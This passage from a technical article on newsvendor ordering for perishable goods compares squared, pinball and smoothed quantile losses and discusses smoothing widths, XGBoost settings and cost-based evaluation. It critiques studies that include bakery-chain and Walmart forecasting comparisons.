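A simulation in the same paper gave a contrary result. The researchers generated demand from five distributions, with costs of 5 and 1 and up to 200 combinations of inputs. With uniform demand and 200 combinations, the squared-cost network had the lowest costs of all ten methods. Squared weights would explain this, because they lead to the right order for uniform demand and give a much steadier estimate, which helps when each combination has only about 50 records for training and validation. First-power weights would have left the cost about 15% above the minimum. The 13% gap is therefore good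 evidence against the smooth loss the researchers trained on, but it may not measure the effect of squaring the weights.

### A comparison scored by squared error

Zhang and Gao compared the two losses on the same data, with 9,877 records for training and 3,293 for testing. Their theoretical objection to the squared cost is sound, because if every day has the same inputs, the model produces a single order, and minimizing the squared cost does not give the newsvendor order.

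Their experiment is much weaker evidence. At cost ratios from 1 to 10, the network trained on the newsvendor cost performed well on new data, and they concluded that it was the better choice. But they scored both networks by plain squared error rather than the newsvendor cost, and squared error favors forecasts close to the mean. In the running example, the order under the squared cost is further from the mean than the best order. The network trained on the newsvendor cost would therefore score better than the one trained on the squared cost even if both had learned their targets perfectly, and a network that ignored the unequal costs would score better than either.

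The printed definitions of both losses swap the costs, multiplying the surplus by the shortage cost and the shortage by the overage cost, although the formula for the slope assigns them correctly. If the software followed these definitions, the networks would have ordered too little at ratios above 1.

Zhang and Gao's test with outliers is more informative. They drew 1,000 records at random and multiplied demand by ten wherever it exceeded 60, which produced 142 outliers. At a cost ratio of about 2.7, the outliers pulled the squared-cost network's forecasts toward them but had little effect on the other network's. That fits the five-day example, and ignoring the outliers is reasonable at this ratio. At ratios above about 6, however, τ exceeds the share of ordinary days, so a model without useful inputs should order enough to cover some of the outliers. Whether a forecast should ignore exceptional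 demand depends on the costs and on whether the record is a mistake.

Both studies are early and use the same data set. Zhang and Gao identify it as the Foodmart database, which is distributed as sample data for the analysis software Mondrian and may not contain sales from a real shop.

Later work has not directly settled whether to square the newsvendor cost. *Asymmetric loss function in product-level sales forecasting* (2023) found that, on transactional sales data, a loss derived from the newsvendor model led to lower costs than a symmetric loss. This supports accounting for unequal costs but provides little evidence on whether to square them. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) cites the work of Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues as an example of training on the quantile loss, without the square. A new comparison on perishable goods, scored by the newsvendor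 cost, would be useful, but the exponential example is enough reason not to square the cost by default.

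## Smooth approximations that keep the quantile as the target

A forecaster who needs a loss with a second derivative can round off the newsvendor cost's corner at zero error and leave its two linear pieces almost unchanged. Squaring the cost or switching to LINEX, by contrast, changes the loss for errors of every size. With the rounded loss, the best forecast is close to the τ-quantile and approaches it as the rounded region shrinks. The smoothing width h, measured in units of demand, sets the size of that region.

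### Four ways to round the corner

Each loss below approximates the pinball loss, so multiplying it by c_u + c_o gives an approximate newsvendor cost. The slopes are with respect to the error u = D − q. The slope with respect to the order q has the opposite sign, but the second derivative is the same.

The softplus loss, which Sluijterman and colleagues trace to a 2011 paper by Zheng, is

τu + h ln(1 + exp(−u/h)).

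Its slope is τ − 1/(1 + exp(u/h)), and its second derivative is

exp(u/h) / [h (1 + exp(u/h))²].

The formula equals the pinball loss plus h ln(1 + exp(−|u|/h)), a term that is 0.69h at zero error and shrinks quickly as the error grows in either direction. Programs should use this form because the exp(−u/h) in the original formula overflows a 32-bit number once the surplus exceeds about 89h.

The Huber pinball loss takes its name from the statistician Peter Huber, not from the author of the bakery study. Cannon used it for neural networks in 2011. Let a be τ for a shortage and 1 − τ for a surplus. The loss is

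a × u²/(2h) when |u| ≤ h

a × (|u| − h/2) when |u| > h.

Inside the band, the slope is a × u/h and the second derivative is a/h. Outside it, the slope is τ or −(1 − τ), as in the pinball loss, and the second derivative is zero.

Sluijterman and colleagues proposed the arctan pinball loss for XGBoost:

(τ − 1/2 + arctan(u/h)/π) u + h/π.

Its slope is

τ − 1/2 + arctan(u/h)/π + (u/h) / [π(1 + u²/h²)],

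and its second derivative is

2 / [πh (1 + u²/h²)²].

Convolution smoothing averages the pinball loss over small random shifts of the error. Fernandes, Guerre and Horta (2019), in *Smoothing quantile regressions*, proposed it for quantile regression, and He, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference*, developed the theory for models with many inputs and wrote fast software. If the shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation h, the loss is

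u [τ − Φ(−u/h)] + h φ(u/h),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The slope is τ − Φ(−u/h) and the second derivative is φ(u/h)/h.

Some printed versions of these formulas contain errors that would break a program. Sluijterman and colleagues print the inner part of the Huber function as u²/2 without dividing by the width, so the loss jumps at the edge of the band unless the width is 1. Yao and Franklin multiply the surplus side of the Huber loss by τ − 1 instead of 1 − τ, so the loss would keep falling as the order grew. They also swap the two branches of the slope with each other under two other shift distributions, the Laplace and the triangular. Their software presumably had the right signs, since the results would otherwise make no sense. A forecaster can catch such errors by comparing the coded slope with the change in the loss over a tiny step, divided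 by the size of the step.

### The quantile of demand plus noise

The slope of each of these losses rises from −(1 − τ) for large surpluses to τ for large shortages, a total rise of 1. The second derivative therefore integrates to 1 for any width h. It is also never negative, so it is a probability density. As h shrinks to zero, the density becomes taller and narrower, and in the limit all the curvature is at zero error, as in the pinball loss.

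In convolution smoothing, this density describes artificial random noise added to demand. The smoothed loss is the expected pinball loss of u + hV, where the noise V is independent of demand and symmetric around zero. Since u + hV = (D + hV) − q, the order that minimizes the expected smoothed loss is the τ-quantile of D + hV.

Softplus is the case where V follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal. He and colleagues note that Amemiya used this version in 1982 as a technical device in a proof. The arctan loss is also a case of convolution smoothing, because its second derivative is the density of a Student-t variable with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have standard deviation h. This distribution has much fatter tails than the logistic. The Huber pinball loss is a case of convolution smoothing only when τ = 1/2, because otherwise its curvature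 differs between shortages and surpluses.

An older method, from Horowitz (1998), replaces the jump in the pinball loss with a smooth curve G that rises from 0 to 1, giving u[τ − G(−u/h)]. If G is the normal distribution function, the second derivative is negative for errors larger than 1.4h, so the loss is not convex and a search can stop at a point that is not the minimum. He et al. found that fitting with this method took much longer at τ = 0.1 and 0.9. Apart from a constant, the arctan loss has the same form, with the Cauchy distribution function as G, but it remains convex.

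Fernandes and colleagues show that, with no inputs, the smoothed order solves F(q) = τ with a smoothed version of F. The smoothed version counts each past day as a fraction, rather than as 1 if demand was at or below q and 0 otherwise. For the five days of 80, 95, 100, 110 and 125 loaves and normal noise with h = 10, the days count as 1.00, 0.98, 0.93, 0.69 and 0.16 at an order of 114.9. These add up to about 3.75, or 0.75 of the five days. That order would have cost 21.0 a day on average, compared with 20.0 for an order of 110.

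Smoothing also breaks ties. In the earlier four-day example, every order from 110 to 125 loaves costs the same. Smoothing with narrow normal noise selects 117.5, the middle of that range, although 110 would leave less waste.

### How far smoothing moves the order

In the running example, adding normal noise of width h raises the standard deviation of demand from 20 loaves to √(400 + h²), so the order becomes

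100 + 0.674 × √(400 + h²).

The Huber pinball loss moves the order the other way. A very wide band makes the loss quadratic for nearly every error, with weights of τ and 1 − τ, so the target moves from the quantile towards the expectile, which is 108.7 here. The table compares both with the best order of 113.5.

| Width | Order, normal noise | Added cost | Order, Huber pinball | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
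| 2 | 113.6 | under 0.01% | 113.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 115.1 | 0.3% | 111.4 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 119.1 | 3.6% | 110.1 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 130.2 | 28% | 109.0 | 2.7% |

Ordering the mean adds 26% to the cost, and smoothing with normal noise at a width of 40 adds more than that. The Huber loss adds less at large widths because its order never falls below the expectile.

At small widths, the Huber loss has the larger bias. For convolution smoothing, He and colleagues derive a bias that in the one-order case amounts to a shift of about

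−v h² f′(q)/(2f(q)),

where f is the density of demand, f′ is its slope, and v is the variance of V. Halving a small width therefore cuts the shift to a quarter. The shift of the Huber order is about −(τ − 1/2)h, so halving the width only halves it. The reason is that the Huber band weakens the pull of small errors on both sides of the order. About equally many days fall just above and just below it, but each shortage pulls three times as hard as a surplus at τ = 0.75, so the upward pull loses more.

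He and colleagues tried fitting quantiles with a Huber loss whose width shrank at each step. The method was numerically unstable unless they controlled the smallest width very carefully, and its estimates were less accurate than those of ordinary quantile regression.

The repair is easy because only the |u| term of the pinball loss has a corner. Rounding |u| with a Huber curve and leaving the linear term unchanged is the same as adding uniform noise between −h and h. With a width of 10, this gives an order of 114.0.

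The same width adds different amounts of noise depending on the loss. A softplus width of 10 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 18, which moves the order to 117.8 and adds 2.2% to the cost. An arctan width of 10 gives an order of 114.6 and adds 0.2% to the cost. Dividing a normal or arctan width by about 1.8 gives the softplus width that matches its noise.

### Why small shifts cost little

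The expected cost is nearly flat around the best order. Its second derivative there is about 0.064 for the loaves, so a shift of Δ loaves adds about 0.032Δ² to the daily cost. The 1.6-loaf shift at width 10 adds 0.08 to a cost of 25.4. For convolution smoothing, the shift grows with h² and the added cost grows with the square of the shift, so doubling a small width multiplies the added cost by about 16.

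The same width adds more to the cost when τ is high. With costs of 19 and 1, τ is 0.95 and a normal width of 10 adds 1.7% to the cost, compared with 0.3% at τ = 0.75.

The width relative to the uncertainty in demand matters most. If the standard deviation were 2 loaves instead of 20, a width of 10 would raise the order from 101.3 to 106.9 and the daily cost from 2.5 to 6.9. A forecaster who uses one width for many products can therefore get good orders for those with volatile demand but poor orders for those with steady demand.

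The direction of the shift depends on the slope of the demand density at the order. Sluijterman and colleagues say that smoothing raises forecasts for τ above 0.5 and lowers them for τ below 0.5, which is true for normal demand but not for every distribution. With exponential demand, the density falls everywhere above zero, so a small amount of smoothing raises the order even at low τ.

He and colleagues show that if forecast errors have the same distribution every day, the bias falls mainly on the intercept. The forecaster can then remove most of it by adding the τ-quantile of past errors to every forecast, as XGBoost does within each leaf. A single correction works less well when uncertainty varies. In the earlier example, where errors had a standard deviation of 10 loaves on weekdays and 50 on Saturdays, normal smoothing with a width of 10 would make the weekday order 2.8 loaves too high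 and the Saturday order 0.7 too high.

### When smoothing improves the estimate

A little bias can be worthwhile because smoothing also makes the fitted order vary less from sample to sample. Smoothing gives partial weight to each day near the quantile, so the order depends less on the few days that happen to lie closest to it. Fernandes and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a suitable smoothing width gives a lower mean squared error than the unsmoothed fit.

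He and colleagues give a formula for the best width when errors do not depend on the inputs. For a single order and normal noise, it reduces to

h³ = 0.564 f(q) / (n f′(q)²),

where n is the number of past days. In the running example, this gives about 8.5 loaves for 50 days and 3.1 for 1,000. At τ = 0.95 and 50 days it gives about 7. With 50 days and a width of 8.5, the large-sample variance formula implies a typical miss of 3.5 loaves instead of 3.9, and an added cost of 0.39 a day instead of 0.47. Fit-then-correct still does better, at 3.1 loaves and 0.31, if demand really is normal. Smoothing recovers about half of that advantage without assuming any shape for demand.

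The formula requires the slope of the density, which is hard to estimate. Fernandes and colleagues avoid this by taking a standard rule of thumb from density estimation and applying it to the errors of an unsmoothed fit. He and colleagues use the simpler default

h = [(p + ln n)/n]^(2/5),

where p is the number of inputs. In their test with 2,000 observations and 100 inputs, this gave a width of 0.31, and smoothed estimates were more accurate than unsmoothed ones over a range of widths around it.

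This default width has no units, so demand has to be standardized first. With p = 1 and 50 days, the default is 0.40. That is 0.40 loaves if the shop records demand in loaves, which has almost no effect, but 40 loaves if it records demand in hundreds of loaves, the width that does more harm than ordering the mean.

For linear models, the main benefit of smoothing is speed on large data sets. He and colleagues give an example with stock returns, where 2 million training records and 920 inputs may cause a standard exact solver to run out of memory on a personal computer. A bakery chain with 150 shops and 50 products would collect a similar number of records, about 2.7 million a year if recorded daily. *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression* (2021) combines convolution smoothing with penalties that set most coefficients to zero, for data with very many candidate inputs. A single shop with a few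 years of sales does not need either method.

### Curvature far from zero

XGBoost divides by the second derivative of the loss, so Sluijterman and colleagues wanted a loss whose second derivative does not vanish for large errors. The table shows the second derivative for a width of 0.1, with errors measured in standard deviations of the target.

| Loss | Error 0 | Error 0.5 | Error 1 | Error 2 |
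|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctan | 6.4 | 0.0094 | 0.00062 | 0.00004 |
| Softplus | 2.5 | 0.067 | 0.00045 | 0.00000002 |
| Convolution, normal noise | 4.0 | 0.000015 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Huber pinball, τ = 0.75 | 7.5 or 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arctan loss has the most curvature at large errors because its curvature declines as a power of the error rather than exponentially, but softplus has more at an error of 0.5. Sluijterman and colleagues report that both softplus and the Huber loss caused problems in XGBoost. The Huber loss needed such a large penalty λ that training became gradient descent with very small steps.

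Even the arctan loss can produce far too large a correction when λ = 0. For example, if a leaf contains a single day with a shortage of one standard deviation and τ = 0.75, the leaf-weight formula gives a correction of 0.75/0.00062, or about 1,200 standard deviations.

Large leaves behave much better because the average second derivative over many days approximates the density of demand at the current forecast, which is the curvature that Newton's method needs. This holds for convolution smoothing with any noise distribution, so the loss's curvature at errors far from zero matters mainly when few days lie near the forecast, as in small leaves or early in training. If errors are normal, a leaf of 20 days has on average about one day within 0.1 standard deviations of the 0.75-quantile, and fewer than half of such leaves would have a day that close to the 0.95-quantile.

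Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend several settings to use together:

- standardize the target and choose a width between 0.05 and 0.1;
- set `min_child_weight` to zero;
- lower the learning rate, the share of each correction that XGBoost applies, to 0.05;
- limit each leaf's correction to 0.5 with the `max_delta_step` setting.

The last two settings together limit a forecast's movement to 0.025 standard deviations per tree. With 100 trees, the smallest number in the search, no forecast can move more than 2.5 standard deviations from its starting value. A shop with very large holiday peaks would need more trees or looser limits.

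Standardizing by the overall spread of the target can also leave the width too large. If weekday, season and location explain most of the variation in sales, the remaining errors may be much smaller than the overall standard deviation. In the tests on six public data sets, increasing the width from 0.05 to 0.1 raised the average pinball loss from 0.21 to 0.26 on a small yacht-design set and widened its 90% intervals from 2.8 to 4.9. On most of the other sets, the two widths performed almost equally. The yacht result may be because the remaining errors in that set were small relative to the overall spread.

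In their tests, neither method was more accurate overall. The arctan loss gave a pinball loss similar to or slightly lower than that of XGBoost's built-in objective on most of the public datasets, but a higher one on an energy dataset (0.22 against 0.17). On four Dutch electricity substations, it was slightly better for two and slightly worse for two. Its clear advantage was that forecasts of different quantiles crossed much less often.

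### Tests on air pollution

Yao and Franklin also compared several widths, applied to standardized targets. Their real readings come from 2018, a year of large wildfires, and their simulation covers 50 sites with occasional severe spikes. In each test they left out one site and trained on the others. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, combines the pinball loss at levels from 0.05 to 0.95, and lower is better. In the table, one set of trees forecasts all the quantiles together, and "crossing" is the share of cases with any quantiles in the wrong order.

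| Loss | Width | Simulated: score | Simulated: crossing | Real: score | Real: crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in, unsmoothed | none | 2.72 | 12% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Huber pinball | 0.1 | 2.77 | 15% | 2.65 | 75% |
| Huber pinball | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2% | 1.59 | 31% |
| Huber pinball | 1.0 | 2.83 | 1% | 1.21 | 4% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 2.74 | 1% | 1.20 | 2% |
| Arctan | 0.5 | 3.24 | 0% | 1.79 | 0% |
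| Arctan | 1.0 | 4.35 | 0% | 2.85 | 0% |
| Convolution, Laplace noise | 0.1 | 2.74 | 2% | 2.03 | 45% |
| Convolution, Laplace noise | 0.5 | 2.85 | 0% | 1.41 | 0% |
| Convolution, Laplace noise | 1.0 | 3.36 | 0% | 1.99 | 0% |
| Convolution, normal noise | 0.1 | 2.75 | 3% | 2.53 | 57% |
| Convolution, normal noise | 0.5 | 2.79 | 0% | 1.36 | 0% |
| Convolution, normal noise | 1.0 | 3.19 | 0% | 1.89 | 0% |

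The unsmoothed objective keeps its small lead over the smoothed versions at every width in the table. The results on real data at a width of 0.1 support the argument about curvature. Bias should be small at that width, yet the scores are 2.65 for the Huber loss, 2.53 for normal noise, 2.03 for Laplace noise and 1.20 for arctan, which is the same order as their curvature at large errors.

The simulation also shows the direction of the bias. As the width rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals fell from 82% to 69% with the Huber loss and rose from 90% to 99% with convolution smoothing using normal noise. A seller with a high τ would therefore order too little with a wide Huber loss and too much with wide convolution smoothing.

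The poor scores of the arctan loss at large widths are harder to explain. At a width of 1, the noise alone should make a 90% interval about 3.3 standard deviations wide for normal noise, 4.6 for Laplace noise and 2.7 for arctan. In the simulation, the intervals were 0.42, 0.55 and 1.43 times as wide as the range of the data. The normal and Laplace intervals are roughly in the expected proportion, but the arctan interval is about four times too wide relative to them. If the code left the last term out of the arctan slope, the noise would follow a Cauchy distribution, which would widen the interval by about this much. This is only a guess, but the result is weak evidence against the loss itself.

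Fitting separate trees for each quantile changed the ranking on the real data. The built-in objective scored 1.33, worse than arctan at 1.20 and the Huber loss at 1.22, each with its best width. It also did worse on a score for 90% intervals, which depends on the 0.05- and 0.95-quantiles, at 32.6 against 25.4 for Laplace noise. In the simulation, the built-in objective stayed slightly ahead on both scores. A seller who needs only one quantile fits a separate model for it, so the real-data result is a good reason to test a smooth loss at least once.

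Smoothing also helped when Yao and Franklin estimated how often pollution would exceed a health limit. The real data contained 736 such readings. Convolution with normal noise predicted 747, while the built-in objective predicted 672. A shop faces a similar task when it estimates the probability of selling out at several possible order quantities.

These are not demand data, and leaving out a whole site is more like forecasting demand for a new shop than forecasting tomorrow's demand at an existing one. Yao and Franklin also chose the tree settings for squared error and used them for every loss, which may have disadvantaged losses with small second derivatives.

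### Choosing a loss and a width

1. Start with an unsmoothed fit if the method allows it, as most do. The result is the baseline that a smooth loss has to beat.

2. Match the loss to the fitting method. For linear models with millions of records, or for Newton's method, convolution with normal noise is a good choice. Softplus is convenient for a neural network when the algorithm requires a smooth loss. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, have such a case, since their convergence proof assumes a slope without jumps and they train newsvendor orders on a smoothed cost. For XGBoost with a user-written loss, arctan is the safest choice, with the step limits above. The standard Huber pinball loss has little to recommend it, because rounding only |u| is just as easy and has less bias.

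3. Measure the width against typical forecast errors, not against the overall spread of sales. With normal noise and about 50 days of data, a third of the errors' standard deviation is a reasonable start. With 1,000 days, a sixth is enough. These figures assume a model with few parameters and roughly normal errors. If τ is 0.9 or more, start somewhat lower. In XGBoost, a very small width can make the fit unstable even when there are plenty of data.

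4. Fit the model at several widths, such as half and twice the starting value, and compare the orders by the original newsvendor cost on days that the model has not seen. The smoothed loss cannot serve for this comparison. For a given set of errors, convolution smoothing always raises the loss as the width grows, so it would favor the smallest width, while the Huber loss falls and would favor the largest.

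5. If several widths cost about the same, choose the smallest one that fits reliably. If none of them beats the unsmoothed baseline, keep the baseline.

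## Testing an asymmetric loss on perishable goods

A seller mainly wants to know whether a new method's orders cost less than the current ones. It is harder to tell whether the loss function caused any savings, because a new method usually also changes the model and inputs.

### Scoring the held-out days

The days held out for testing should come after the training days. If the days were shuffled, a model could train on the days on either side of a holiday and then be tested on the holiday itself. Huber's test at the German bakery chain uses up to 63 weeks for training and the next 25 for testing. The models forecast one day ahead, and most are refitted every ten days on a moving window, much as a bakery would do in practice.

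All orders, including those derived from a smooth surrogate loss, should be scored with the original newsvendor cost. *Mincer-Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions* makes the same point about any forecast produced under an asymmetric loss.

The test should also report the average surplus and the average shortage separately. In the running example, orders of 100 and 130 loaves have almost the same expected cost, 31.9 and 32.3 a day, but the first wastes 8 loaves a day and the second almost 31. That difference would matter to a shop with a waste target.

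Next, count the days on which demand stayed within the order. If the orders are right, the share should be close to τ. Over n independent days its standard error is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n),

which is 2.3 percentage points for 365 days at τ = 0.75. A share between about 70.5% and 79.5% is therefore consistent with correct orders. With only 28 test days the standard error is 8.2 points, and the check can detect only gross mistakes.

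Pooling several shops reduces the standard error less than it would if their results were independent, because a rainy day keeps customers away from all of them. Five shops over a year give 1,825 shop-days. The standard error would be 1.0 point if these were independent, but it is 1.5 points if the correlation between any two shops' results on the same day is 0.3.

The test should also check the share for each day of the week. In the earlier example with a single margin taken from all past errors, the shop met all demand on 75% of days but on only 56% of Saturdays. A year of data would probably reveal this gap, since the standard error with 52 Saturdays is 6 points.

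A method can pass this check and still produce costly orders. In Huber's results for τ = 0.95, orders from two versions of the same neural network met all demand on 95% of days, yet one version cost 11% more than the other. The share measures how often the shop ran out, not how far each order was from demand. Across products, shops and cost ratios, the median rank correlation between a method's cost and its distance from the target share was only 0.42.

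### Comparing costs day by day

Two methods face the same demand each day, so the comparison should use the difference between their costs on that day, which cancels most of the random variation. Suppose we want to show that ordering 113.5 loaves costs less than ordering 117.2, the quantity that minimizes the expected squared newsvendor cost. The expected difference is about 0.42 a day. With paired costs, it takes about 800 independent days for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. It would take about 17,000 if we treated the two sets of costs as unrelated samples.

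Even 800 days is more than two years for one product at one shop. A chain can get an answer sooner by using many products, but it should calculate the standard error from daily totals of the differences across all products and shops, because a bad day can affect every shop. Weekly totals are better because they also allow for errors that last several days.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a popular test for paired data, can mislead when applied to daily costs. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. Suppose c_u = 9 and c_o = 1, and a shop stocks one extra loaf a day for 100 days. The loaf is left over on 85 days, which costs 85 in total, and sells on 15 days, which saves 135, so the shop gains 50. The test still favors not stocking the loaf, because the 85 losses have a total rank of 3,655 and the 15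 savings have a total rank of 1,395.

The 85 losses are the smaller differences and take ranks 1 to 85, which sum to 3,655. The 15 gains take ranks 86 to 100, which sum to 1,395. The test would therefore reject the loaf at any usual significance level, even though it is profitable. Ranks show that a missed sale costs more than a leftover, but not that it costs nine times as much. The seller pays the total, so the test should be on the mean difference, for example with a confidence interval from resampled weeks.

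The forecaster should repeat the whole comparison at several cost ratios. The seller may not know the costs exactly, and direct fit tends to do worse as τ rises, so a result at one ratio is a poor guide to results at another. Each ratio calls for different orders, so the forecaster has to compute new ones rather than reprice one set. This means refitting a directly fitted model, while fit-then-correct only needs a new margin. With several methods and ratios, some method will win somewhere by chance, so the forecaster should decide beforehand which ratio matters most.

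### Isolating the effect of the loss

To measure the loss function's effect, the forecaster fits the same model to the same days and inputs and changes only the method of setting the order quantity.

| Comparison | What the difference in cost measures |
|---|---|
| Symmetric loss without a margin, then with one | The value of ordering a quantile instead of the mean |
| Symmetric loss with a margin, then pinball loss | The effect of direct fit |
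| Pinball loss, then a smooth surrogate | The effect of smoothing |
| Weekday quantile, then any of the above | The value of the model and its inputs |

Only the second row tests the asymmetric loss. Zhou and colleagues' comparison cannot test it because it leaves out the margin.

The margin should come from errors on days the model was not fitted to, since a flexible model's errors on its training days are too small. If uncertainty differs between weekdays, the test should also include a version with a separate margin for each weekday. Otherwise direct fit may perform better only because its margin was allowed to vary.

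Each version needs the same number of tuning attempts, and its final settings should be those with the lowest newsvendor cost on a validation period. In the basket-data experiment described earlier, Zhang and Gao chose the size of their network under the squared cost and then reused it for the newsvendor cost, which may have put the newsvendor version at a disadvantage.

The baseline is the τ-quantile of past demand on the same day of the week. With τ = 0.75 and 63 past Saturdays, for example, the shop sorts demand on those Saturdays and sets its Saturday order to the 48th-lowest value. A spreadsheet can do this, so a model is worth maintaining only if it beats this baseline.

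The baseline's cost depends surprisingly heavily on how many weeks of history it uses. Huber tested a similar baseline, the median for each weekday plus a quantile of past errors. At τ = 0.7, it cost 30% more than the best method when it used 63 weeks of history but only 12% more when it used 13, presumably because the older weeks came from other seasons. Giving the baseline all the data can therefore make a new model look much better than it is.

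### The German bakery chain

Huber's study comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss function. It covers six kinds of bun and five breads at five shops, open Monday to Saturday. That makes 55 orders a day, or 8,250 over the 150 test days. When a product sold out, Huber estimated that day's demand from the usual pattern of sales through the day. Huber fixed c_u + c_o at 1 and used six splits between them, giving values of τ from 0.5 to 0.95.

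The study compares linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, fitting each both directly under the pinball loss and under squared error with a margin added afterwards. It calculates the margin either from a normal distribution or from the quantile of past errors. The table uses margins from past errors and shows how much more each method cost than the cheapest method at that τ. The linear models, trees and networks here learned from all products and shops together, with additional inputs such as weather and location.

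| Method | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday median, margin | 31.8% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Exponential smoothing, margin | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Linear, margin | 5.4% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Linear, direct fit | 5.1% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| Trees, margin | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
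| Trees, direct fit | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Networks, margin | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Networks, direct fit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 11.2% |

Direct fit cut costs by less than 1% for the networks and the linear model at τ = 0.5 and 0.6. It never helped the trees. From τ = 0.7 upwards it raised costs for all three models, by 7% to 10% at τ = 0.95. So almost none of the savings in this study can be credited to the asymmetric loss.

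Better forecasting saved much more. At τ = 0.7, a network with a margin cost 8.2% more than the best method when it was trained on one product at one shop, and 0.3% more when it was trained on all products and shops with the additional inputs. The published abstract of *A data-driven newsvendor problem*, the journal version of this work, also concludes that the benefit of improved forecasting outweighs the others. Another abstract, probably an earlier one, instead emphasizes that a neural network fitted directly to the quantile beat established methods in most cases. The two abstracts are compatible, because the network forecast better than the established methods and a version with a margin would have beaten them too.

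Huber suggests that more tuning at each τ, with different input scaling, might improve direct fit. That is plausible, but in theory direct fit should also do worse at high τ, where few days lie above the quantile. The penalty is much larger than expected from the formulas for a single order, perhaps because a flexible model has many more parameters to estimate from those few days.

High values of τ may also be more relevant to bakeries than Huber suggests. The thesis describes service levels of 0.9 and above as uncommon in the industry, but a later section of the same chapter lists buns that sell for 0.30 to 0.60 euros and, by expert judgement, cost 0.06 euros to make. If leftovers are worthless and goodwill is ignored, these figures give a τ of 0.80 to 0.90, a range where direct fit was already performing worse.

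One result does favor direct fitting. With only six weeks of training data and τ = 0.7, the directly fitted network cost 19% more than the best method trained on all the data, while the pooled network with a margin from past errors cost 36% more. The network with the margin met all demand on only 58% of days, short of the 70% target. It probably overfitted the six weeks of data, which made its past errors, and therefore its margin, small. Exponential smoothing with a margin based on a normal distribution beat both networks, costing only 12% more, so a new shop would have little reason to use a network.

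In the study, forecasts with a lower root mean squared error also nearly always led to lower costs, with a median rank correlation of 0.94. This is consistent with the earlier warning about choosing models by squared error, because Huber measured forecast accuracy before adding the margin, and order costs after adding it. Squared error is a reasonable way to choose a forecast of the mean that will get a margin later, but a bad way to judge the order itself.

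### Comparisons that change several things at once

For *Making the Newsvendor Smart* (2020), Seubert, Stein and colleagues worked with a bakery chain with 40 shops in southern Germany. They reconstructed demand from the sales records, built an ordering system from neural networks and compared two data-driven newsvendor methods. Both significantly outperformed the chain's human planners, with cost savings of up to 30%.

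This is encouraging for a bakery that still orders by hand, although the 30% saving is the best case. The comparison with planners does not show whether the saving came from the loss or from better forecasts, because the networks replaced both the planners' forecasts and their margins. Under normal demand, a planner who ordered the mean at a cost ratio of 4 to 1 could save 30% by adding the right margin without changing the forecast. A planner who already used the right margin could save the same amount by reducing the standard deviation of the forecast error by 30%.

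The Mincer-Zarnowitz paper shows how quantile regression can recover the unknown parameter of the asymmetric loss behind a set of past forecasts, and the same method might work on the planners' past orders. If a bakery's orders matched a τ of 0.6 when its costs implied 0.8, at least part of the saving would come from correcting the margin.

The 2023 study of product-level sales, cited in the discussion of the squared cost, found lower costs under an asymmetric loss than under a symmetric one. That gain can be attributed to fitting the asymmetric loss directly only if costs are also lower than those of the symmetric forecast with a margin added.

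A fit-then-correct method also won VN2, a retail inventory competition. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the winning entry, which forecasts demand with CatBoost, a boosted-tree library, using inputs that flag past stockouts and giving recent observations more weight. The unequal costs are left out of the fitting step, and a separate ordering rule then accounts for them and for the lead time. One win doesn't show which part of the method mattered, and the competition problem had a lead time that a daily bread order does not.

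### When the most accurate forecast costs more

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) compared seven forecasting models by the cost of the orders they led to. The data were daily Walmart sales from one food department in California, with the last 28 days held out. A surplus unit cost 1, and a missing unit cost 2, 5 or 10.

The two best models were neural networks, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (temporal CNN). The LSTM reads past sales in sequence and carries a memory forward, while the temporal CNN applies the same filters along the whole series. The LSTM had the lowest root mean squared error, and it also had the lowest cost when each missing unit cost 2. When each missing unit cost 5 or 10, the temporal CNN had a lower cost than the LSTM.

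Marik and colleagues ordered the forecast amount, or zero if the forecast was negative, without adding a margin or using a quantile. The orders were therefore the same at all three shortage costs, so we can calculate the average shortage from the reported costs. For the LSTM, raising the shortage cost from 2 to 5 raised the daily cost from 1.858 to 3.704, so the average shortage was 1.846/3, or about 0.615 units, and the rest of the cost came from surplus.

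| Model | Root mean squared error | Surplus per day | Shortage per day | Cost at 2 | Cost at 5 | Cost at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 0.627 | 0.615 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 0.697 | 0.595 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |

Each model's surplus and shortage add up to its reported mean absolute error (1.243 and 1.293), which confirms the calculation. The temporal CNN had 0.07 more surplus and 0.02 less shortage, so it ordered about 0.09 more units per day on average. Since 0.07/0.02 is 3.5, it is cheaper when a missing unit costs more than 3.5 times as much as a surplus one.

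The temporal CNN did better at high shortage costs because its forecasts happened to be higher. Marik and colleagues describe it as the most robust model across cost ratios and suggest that what it learned generalizes better under asymmetric penalties, but the split between surplus and shortage supports the simpler explanation. Adding a small margin to the LSTM's forecasts might have cost less than using either model unadjusted.

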